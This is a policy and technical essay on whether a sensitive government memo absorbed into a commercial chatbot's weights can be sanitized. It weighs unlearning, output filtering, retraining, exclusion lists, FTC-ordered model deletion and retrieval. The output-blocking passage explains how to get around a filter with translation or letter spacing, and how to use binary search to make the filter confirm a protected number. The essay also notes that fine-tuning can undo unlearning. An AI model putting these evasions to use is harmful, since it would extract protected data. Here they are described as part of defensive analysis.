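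A vendor also copies a model's weights to every data center that runs the model, keeps backups and earlier versions, and may compress the model or use it to train smaller ones. Every full copy would contain the same trace of the memo.

Neither the July draft nor NSA's manual mentions machine unlearning or model weights. DoD's guide to AI cybersecurity risks and the GSA clause do cover weights, but only disposing of them entirely, which is much easier than removing one text and keeping the rest.

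NSA's manual covers only physical devices. NSA does invite questions about storage devices the manual doesn't cover, and its Center for Storage Device Sanitization Research could presumably give an opinion on weights. For detailed techniques, NIST recommends standard 2883 from IEEE, an engineering association. But IEEE's guidance for cloud and virtual storage was still in development, according to *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation from the storage industry group SNIA.

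### Do the weights contain the text?

If weights never contain a training text, there is nothing in them to sanitize. European courts and regulators have reached opposite conclusions about whether weights contain training texts, though they were applying copyright and privacy law.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled that memorizing the lyrics in a model was an act of copying, as was repeating them to users (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, 2025). In the translation in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the lyrics are "reproducibly fixed in the models", and the judges left open how memorization works in detail. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, they considered it irrelevant that the model holds the lyrics as probability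 values instead of a plain copy. Simple prompts produced the lyrics, and Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the model gave the memorized words probabilities "often close to 100%".

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests this could mean output filters, or retraining for later versions. OpenAI announced plans to appeal, so the ruling was not yet final.

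On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an AI music company, in a case over songs including "Mambo No. 5" (n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026)). The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still counts as a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The comparison works well for lyrics that a model repeats almost word for word, but badly for a memo whose account number the model has only made a few times easier to guess.

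The High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion a week before the OpenAI ruling. The photo agency Getty Images argued that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" of its pictures that the company had brought into the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, writing that training changes the weights but the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

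Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the case depended on a new and important question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ, according to the UK National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Privacy regulators have had a similar disagreement. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relationships between them. On that view, a person can ask a vendor to correct or delete inputs and outputs, but cannot claim the same rights over the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board held in its Opinion 28/2024 that personal data can remain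 "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The Board's test for whether a model is anonymous therefore depends on how likely it is that personal data can be extracted.

The Board's approach is more convincing for sanitization. Hamburg's description of tokens is accurate, but it would apply equally to a model that recites a novel. Wyczik criticizes the Munich court in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, arguing that it stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by treating a by-product of training as copying. That may be right as copyright law, but a security office has to worry about the by-product as well.

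The two court rulings also conflict less than they seem to when applied to a particular text in a particular model. GEMA could show that the models reproduced its lyrics, while Smith found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. Storage in NIST's sense likewise depends on whether someone can retrieve the data. A memo that appeared once in a model's training data and that the model can't reproduce would probably not count as stored under the Munich reasoning either.

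None of this binds a US agency. According to Taylor Wessing, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US copyright case about training on books, didn't examine whether weights are copies and considered memorization only as a possible source of harm to the market for the books.

### Five measures against five criteria

An agency that applied the standard to the memo anyway would need to know where the target data is, how much effort an attacker would need to recover it, how to check the result, whether the measure reached every copy, and what record the agency would get. The table applies these criteria to five measures a vendor could take.

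| Measure | Known location | Stated attacker effort | Verification | All copies | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored copies | Yes, if the vendor can trace the chat | Yes, with an approved purge technique | Yes, from the tool's report | Difficult, because of backups, legal holds and unlinked chats | Yes, an ordinary certificate |
| Output filtering | No, the text stays in the weights | No, rewording may defeat it | Only for the prompts tested | No, it doesn't protect a stolen copy | Yes, but of blocking, not removal |
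| Approximate unlearning | No, the traces are spread over the weights | No, only the attacks tried so far | Can show failure but not success | Only if the vendor replaces every old copy | Yes, but of a procedure with an uncertain result |
| Certified unlearning | Not needed, since the guarantee covers the whole model | Yes, through ε | By checking the proof and the process | Only if the vendor replaces every old copy | Yes, with ε and its assumptions |
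| Full retraining | Not needed, since the new model never used the text | Yes, the new model gives no help | By auditing the training data and process | Only if the vendor destroys every old copy | Yes, if an auditor watches |

Deleting stored copies is the only measure that fits the standard without adaptation, but the vendor has to delete every copy. If it purges the drive with the officer's chat history but forgets the copy in a training dataset, the memo could still enter the next model.

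Output filtering most clearly fails a sanitization requirement, because it leaves the weights unchanged. It could still keep ordinary users from seeing the memo, so an agency may want it as a temporary measure while the vendor looks for something better.

Certified unlearning comes closest to cryptographic erase, because it puts a number on the remaining risk. Since the guarantee limits an attacker's advantage to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, the protection lost, measured in bits, is at most

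$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\ln 2}$$

With ε at 1, that is about 1.4 bits, so the memo's 30-bit account number would keep at least about 28.5 bits of protection. An agency could write such a figure into a contract. But the known certificates are impractical for a leading commercial model, so no product on the market qualifies for the "yes" in the table.

Full retraining meets the criteria for the new model, but the old weights need sanitizing too. If the vendor had encrypted every copy before storing it and kept control of all the keys, it could use cryptographic erase, which means destroying the keys to make the copies unreadable within seconds. This wouldn't affect a copy that someone had already stolen or downloaded, or smaller models the vendor had trained on the old model's answers. Those smaller models also need to be retrained or withdrawn.

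### The case for accepting unlearning

NIST doesn't require the data to be removed. Cryptographic erase counts as a purge even though it leaves all the encrypted data in place. The standard for clear can be even looser. Some devices, such as basic phones, offer only a factory reset, which may delete the pointers to files but leave the files themselves. Under the draft, this qualifies as clear as long as the user interface doesn't help anyone retrieve the data. A chatbot that has unlearned the memo, and that no customer can get to repeat it, seems to be in much the same position as a phone that has been reset.

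NIST also accepts imperfect sanitization on shared equipment. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a data center drive that holds several customers' data. When one customer leaves, the operator may sanitize only that customer's part, although it can be hard to confirm that nothing spilled into other areas. They write that partial sanitization has benefits worth considering if the alternative is no sanitization at all. Far more people share a commercial model than any drive, and the realistic alternative to unlearning is usually to leave the memo in the weights.

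The standard also allows new methods. For detailed techniques, an agency can follow IEEE, NSA or, in the words of NIST's notice, "an organizationally approved standard". An agency could therefore approve a standard for model weights without waiting for NIST. Because validation includes accepting the remaining risk, the agency could also decide that unlearning is good enough for a contractor's account number, which was already very unlikely to leak.

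The possibility that a future attack might defeat unlearning is not a reason to reject it, because disk sanitization carries the same risk. Connolly reports that NIST no longer accepts degaussing, which wipes a drive with a strong magnetic field, as a way to destroy the drive. NIST also cautions that quantum computers could one day weaken cryptographic erase for data that stays sensitive for decades. Even NSA's definition of sanitization refers only to known techniques.

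### Why today's methods still fall short

However, staff have to specify what "a given level of effort" is. With cryptographic erase, they can calculate it from the length of the key and the strength of the encryption, and decades of public attempts to break the common ciphers support the result. With approximate unlearning, researchers know only which attacks have worked so far, and some, such as brief fine-tuning, took little effort. A method that stops a careless attacker but not one with a modest budget can't count as a purge.

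A factory reset is a better comparison, but whether it holds depends on what the user's interface allows. Some vendors let ordinary customers fine-tune their commercial models, and fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. For those models, approximate unlearning could fail to qualify even as a form of clear. If the vendor publishes the weights, users aren't limited to a restricted interface at all.

Partial sanitization of a drive also requires confidence that the data stayed in areas the operator can reliably sanitize. Encryption can provide that confidence if each customer's data has its own key. The nearest equivalent for a model is a removable set of weights for each batch of chats. Both work because someone separated the data before storing it. NIST's warning about encrypting a drive too late applies to models as well, because an edit made after the memo has mixed with everything else in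 the weights doesn't give the same assurance.

This reply seems decisive for purge, and therefore for CUI on a consumer vendor's servers, but it is weaker for clear. An agency could reasonably accept approximate unlearning as the equivalent of clearing a phone if the text is only mildly sensitive and the vendor used it only in fine-tuning, keeps its weights closed and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. The agency should then record the decision as an accepted risk, so that nobody later mistakes it for proof that the text is gone.

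### What a test and certificate for weights would need

When a sanitization tool reports that it has wiped a disk, the report is good evidence that the data is gone, because the technique has a known effect on that kind of device. An unlearning program, however, can finish without errors and leave the memo recoverable. A test for weights therefore has to measure whether an attacker can still recover the memo, and it has to specify the attacker's access and computing power in advance. A sensible test would cover at least three cases: a large number of prompts through the ordinary interface, fine-tuning through the vendor's own service, and full access to the weights with a stated amount of computing power.

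Testing only the memo isn't enough, since an attack might fail on one text by luck. The vendor would need canaries that it had planted among users' chats before training, then unlearned by the same method as the memo. If an attack recovers none of $n$ canaries, the highest recovery rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

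If none of the 300 canaries is recovered, the recovery rate could still be as high as 1 percent. To lower that upper limit to 0.1 percent, the vendor would need about 3,000 canaries, again with no recoveries. The limit applies to the memo only if the canaries resemble it in length and kind, went through the same training stage, and appeared about as often.

Canaries with random numbers allow a more sensitive check. If a model has no information about a number, its rank among the candidates is random, and its average exposure is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Across 3,000 unlearned canaries, the average should fall within about 0.05 bits of that figure 95 percent of the time. A higher average means the true numbers still rank better than chance. If the average is lower, the vendor pushed them down too far, which can also reveal them. The vendor should publish both results, because the average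 could look good even if the model has a few canaries fully memorized.

The tester would have to repeat all this on compressed and updated versions of the model. Someone other than the vendor should choose the attacks, preferably after the vendor has finished the unlearning, so that the vendor can't tune its method to them.

NIST's certificate for storage media translates fairly easily:

| On a certificate for storage media | On a certificate for weights |
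|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model and serial number | Vendor, model version, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before and after |
| Media type and source | The training stage that used the text, and how many times it appeared, with summaries and edited versions |
| Method and technique | Retraining, certified unlearning or approximate unlearning, with all settings |
| Tool and version | Training code, hardware and numerical precision |
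| Verification method | Each attack, its budget, and the results for the text, the canaries and texts the model never used |
| Destination of the media | Every location of the old and new weights, and every model derived from the old ones |
| Names, date and signatures | The vendor's engineer, the independent tester, the official who accepted the remaining risk, and the date of the next test |

The last entry has no counterpart on a disk certificate. An update could bring the memo back into a model's answers, whereas installing new software on a wiped drive doesn't restore its data. A certificate for weights should therefore expire with every new version.

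Vendors could also publish a statement about their unlearning method before any spill happens. NIST's draft includes a model statement for cryptographic erase, in which a fictional drive maker lists the areas its product leaves unencrypted and says that the procedure doesn't erase the device's logs. In a similar statement, an AI vendor would specify which training stages its method covers, which copies and derived models it doesn't reach, and what happens if the unlearning fails partway. An agency could then compare these statements before signing a contract.

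## What can be done if the text cannot be removed from the model?

If nobody can remove the contracting officer's memo from a model, the agency's best option is usually to make the information useless, for instance by having the contractor switch to a new bank account. This protects against every copy, including any nobody has found, and doesn't depend on the vendor. The vendor can keep the memo out of the dataset before training, but afterward it can only block the text in answers or replace the model.

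### Keeping the memo out of the next dataset

The officer can delete the chat, and the agency can ask the vendor to delete any other copies it holds, including those in backups and training datasets. Without a contract this is only a request, and the vendor may have a rule against immediate deletion. For example, Anthropic explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it required 30-day retention of customer data for its Claude Fable 5 model. It wanted the data to investigate *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

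Deleting one chat doesn't keep a memo out of future training data if a colleague has uploaded the same memo or a crawler later collects a shared chat that contains it. To block those copies, the vendor needs an *exclusion list* that its software checks whenever it assembles a new dataset. No large vendor appears to offer this to agencies as a standard service, so an agency would have to negotiate it.

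The list can consist of *hashes*, short codes that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. A single hash of the whole memo would be nearly useless, because the officer's request comes before the memo in the chat, so the chat's hash would not match. Hashing every run of 50 consecutive tokens works better. The 2,500-token memo has 2,451 such runs, and with a common method their hashes take up about 78 kilobytes. If someone changes one word, up to about 50 hashes no longer match, but the others still do.

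Near-duplicate search tolerates more editing. One widely used method, MinHash, compares the sets of short word sequences in two texts. Let $s$ be the number of sequences the texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. The software applies 100 different hash functions to each text and keeps the smallest value from each. The two texts have the same smallest value with probability $s$. If the software sorts the 100 values into 20 groups of five and flags any pair of texts that agree on a whole group, then

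$$P(\text{flagged}) = 1 - (1 - s^5)^{20}$$

An edited memo with $s = 0.8$ is almost certain to be flagged. But if the memo makes up a quarter of a 10,000-token chat, $s$ is only about 0.25 and the chance of being flagged falls to 2 percent. The vendor should therefore search overlapping, memo-sized pieces instead of whole chats. This search would probably still miss the chatbot's summary, which may share few phrases with the original. A search by meaning could find the summary, but it would also return many more false matches.

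To look for the memo, the vendor needs the text or something derived from it, and sending the full text again would repeat the spill. Hashes are safer for long passages but not for the account number, because an ordinary graphics card can hash all billion nine-digit numbers in about a second. Hashing the number together with the words around it adds little protection, because someone with a redacted copy of the memo could insert each possible number, hash the result and look for a match. The agency should not send a hash of any passage that contains the number.

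A better solution is for the vendor to compute the hashes from the copy it already has before it deletes the chat. If the vendor deletes the chat first, the agency has to supply the text or the hashes itself. The vendor should also drop hashes of standard clauses, or its filter will throw out thousands of harmless contracts.

All this should take the vendor little work, since it already searches its datasets for duplicates. But an exclusion list doesn't affect models already trained on the memo, or other vendors' models.

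### Blocking the text or replacing the model

Once a model has trained on the memo, the agency depends on the vendor, or on someone with power over the vendor.

| Measure | Who can make it happen | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the text in answers | The vendor | Slightly slower answers and some false alarms | Rewordings, and the weights themselves |
| Roll back to an earlier model | The vendor, or possibly the government | The newer model's abilities | Saved copies of the newer model |
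| Leave the memo out of the next model | The vendor | Very little, if it was going to train one anyway | The current model until the vendor withdraws it |
| Retire the model without a replacement | The vendor, a regulator or a court | Lost revenue and disruption for customers | Downloaded or stolen copies, and models derived from it |
| Retrain without the memo | The vendor, a regulator or a court | Possibly $100 million or more | The same copies and derived models |

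**Output blocking** can use the same hashes that an exclusion list uses. Software checks each new run of tokens before the user sees it and stops the answer if it finds a match. This should work reasonably well for the memo's distinctive paragraph, although a user could get around it by asking for a translation or for a space after every letter.

Blocking the account number is riskier, because the filter can confirm a guess. An attacker could ask the chatbot to repeat a list of 1,000 invented numbers. If the filter blocks the answer, the list contains a protected number, and the attacker can find it in about ten more requests by halving the list each time. Covering all billion nine-digit numbers this way takes a million requests, which the vendor ought to notice, but someone with a shortlist needs only a few. The vendor could instead block every nine-digit number in answers about payments.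 That wouldn't reveal which one is real, but it would also block answers that accountants legitimately need.

**Rollback** means putting an earlier model back into service. The agency first has to find out whether the earlier model trained on the same chats.

A vendor can switch off a leading model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a US export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, but its other models stayed available. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

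The suspension is a useful precedent for the practical side of a rollback but a poor one for the memo. As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried about a jailbreak, not training data, and the suspension left the weights intact. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be a reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and by that standard a contractor's account number would be a far weaker reason.

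Usually, the realistic option is to ask the developer to leave the memo out of the next model's training data and withdraw the current model on the normal schedule. The new model must not start from the old model's weights or learn the memo's contents from the old model's answers.

### Could a regulator order the vendor to delete the model?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has made companies destroy models, a remedy lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the FTC's 2019 action against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had illegally collected Facebook users' data. Cambridge Analytica had to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data.

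The best-known case since then is Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company switched on facial recognition for most users without asking them and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. It had 90 days to destroy the models, according to Mintz.

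The FTC could apply the same remedy to a language model trained on improperly obtained data, as CyberScoop's *The FTC’s biggest AI enforcement tool* points out. According to the law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, other enforcers and private litigants have begun to invoke it too, and it is no longer limited to unlawfully collected data.

Deletion can come years after a company receives the data. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, which used them to train facial recognition models. Clarifai deleted three million photos and the models twelve years later, only after the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April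 and that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

An agency would struggle to use these cases against the maker of a leading chatbot. If the officer pasted the memo into an account with training switched on, the vendor did what its terms allowed and deceived nobody. The agency would have a stronger argument if the officer had opted out and the vendor trained on the chat anyway, because that would resemble Everalbum's broken promises. Even then, the FTC would probably act only if many consumers were affected. If the vendor broke a federal contract, the contracting agency would handle the dispute first.

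Deleting the model would also be far out of proportion. Read literally, "in whole or in part" covers a model that trained on four pages among trillions of words, but former commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, quoted by Mintz, described the FTC's authority as extending to relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". Everalbum built its face recognition from users' photos, whereas the memo adds practically nothing to a chatbot's abilities. The FTC's current leadership may be less willing to order deletion at all. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open.

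If the vendor has published the weights, an order can bind the vendor but not everyone who has downloaded them. The vendor could delete its own copies and ask hosting sites to take the model down, but other people, many of them outside US jurisdiction, would still have the original files or compressed and fine-tuned versions. They would also learn what to look for if a public order named the document. I expect a deletion order would do more harm than good unless very few people had downloaded the model.

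### Making the information useless

The agency can start changing the compromised information on the day it discovers the spill, whatever the vendor does. A damage assessment can help it decide what to change first. Suppose the memo's distinctive paragraph covers late deliveries by the current supplier, a plan to drop that supplier in the spring, the most the agency would pay a replacement, and the name of the employee who reported the delays.

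| Content | Can anyone change it? | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | Yes, the contractor and its bank | Pay into a new account and watch for use of the old number |
| Plan to drop the supplier | Yes, until the agency acts on it | Change the date or announce the decision early |
| Maximum price | Partly | Set a new limit, although the old one still hints at the budget |
| Late deliveries | No | Prepare for the supplier to dispute them |
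| Employee's name | No | Warn the employee and watch for retaliation |
| Standard clauses | No need | Nothing |

The account number is the easiest detail to replace, though the agency has to ask the contractor to open a new account. The agency should confirm the new details by calling a number it already had on file. Fraudsters often send fake requests to change bank details, and someone who had read the memo could write a convincing one.

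Suppose changing the account number costs $500 in staff time. By the earlier estimate, the expected loss from the weights is about $360 for a leak that would do $10 million of damage, so that risk alone wouldn't quite justify the change. But a new account number also protects against a breach of the vendor's chat logs, which is the more likely way for the memo to get out.

Changing the number also makes the other measures easier. Once the old number no longer gives access to anything, the agency can send it to the vendor for an exclusion search, or test a model for it, with little risk. The office that owns the information should first confirm that the old number no longer needs protection.

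Plans and prices often lose their value over time. If the agency announces in March that it is dropping the supplier, a model released in June can't reveal the decision early. Facts about people and past events are much harder to deal with. The flood victims in New South Wales can't change their dates of birth or health histories, and nothing can make the Victorian child's court report useless to someone who wants to hurt the family. For information like this, the agency can only warn people, offer them support and try to limit further copies.

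### Holding the model at the level of its data

An agency that controls the model can also treat the weights as being as sensitive as the most sensitive text they were trained on, and let only people cleared for that text use the model. This is similar to relabeling a contaminated drive and moving it to a secure room. Restricting access can't work for a public chatbot, but it suits a model that an agency has fine-tuned on its own computers.

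In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies deliberately train military versions of their models on classified data. The training would happen in a data center accredited for classified work, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The department would remain the only owner of the data, and company employees with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Until then, commercial language models on classified networks had processed secret documents but had not been trained on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The department planned to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

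Since then, the public record has covered using models on classified networks, not training them there. On 1 May, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), agreed to deploy their technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had released virtually no details of the contracts. Warren (2026) asked for their full text, but none of her ten questions is specifically about training on classified data.

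Later that month, CoreWeave and Leidos announced an AI cloud inside accredited classified data centers (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). It could presumably support training as well as everyday use. In September, Biddle (2026) published more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. By then, the department was using commercial models on both classified and unclassified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department does not appear to have confirmed that any of these models has been trained on classified data.

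Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that such a model could reveal secrets to the department's own staff. Engadget reports that if everyone in the department used the same model, people could get information they weren't cleared to see. Accrediting the data center doesn't solve this, because those staff are already inside the secure network.

The strict solution is to let people use the model only if they are cleared for everything in its training data, but this leaves very few users. Intelligence agencies divide secrets into *compartments*, each open only to people who need it for their work. If a model trains on three compartments and a tenth of analysts have access to each, only one analyst in a thousand could use it, assuming access to each compartment is independent of the others. Real access overlaps more, but the problem remains. Training a separate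 model for every combination of ten compartments would take 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023 models. Differential privacy could limit what a shared model reveals, but it would also make the model worse at recalling the facts analysts want.

### Keeping documents outside the weights

*Retrieval* avoids most of this by letting the model look up documents instead of training on them. Software first splits the documents into passages and converts each to an embedding, so that it can search them by meaning. When a user $u$ asks a question $q$, the software finds the $k$ closest passages $d$ in the library $D$ that the user may read:

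$$R(q,u) = \operatorname{top}_k \{\, d \in D : u \text{ may read } d \,\}, \quad \text{ranked by } \operatorname{sim}(q,d)$$

A retrieval system puts passages from a document library into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. The model's weights don't change. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and asks about Chinese military technology. The library that analyst can access has no documents on China, and the model was never trained on any, so it can't reveal secrets from them.

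Retrieval also makes clean-up much easier. If someone adds the wrong document, staff can delete the file, its passages and their embeddings, then sanitize the storage by the usual methods. If the model had been trained on the document, they would need to use unlearning or retraining.

Retrieval can still leak text in several ways. A mislabeled document can reach the wrong user, and passages in a prompt may stay in logs or temporary caches. German writes that secure systems are "often" set to erase questions and answers after each session, so an agency has to check that its own system does. Several of the people German interviewed sell retrieval systems or related software, but their basic argument is sound because it follows from where the documents are stored.

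Training may still work better than retrieval for some tasks. A model trained on thousands of battlefield reports might recognize a pattern that a few retrieved passages would not show. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." A sensible compromise would be to train on material that every user is allowed to see and retrieve the rest.

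Neither approach helps if employees prefer their personal accounts. One US official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official didn't mention using protected text, but saving that much time makes the consumer chatbot very tempting.
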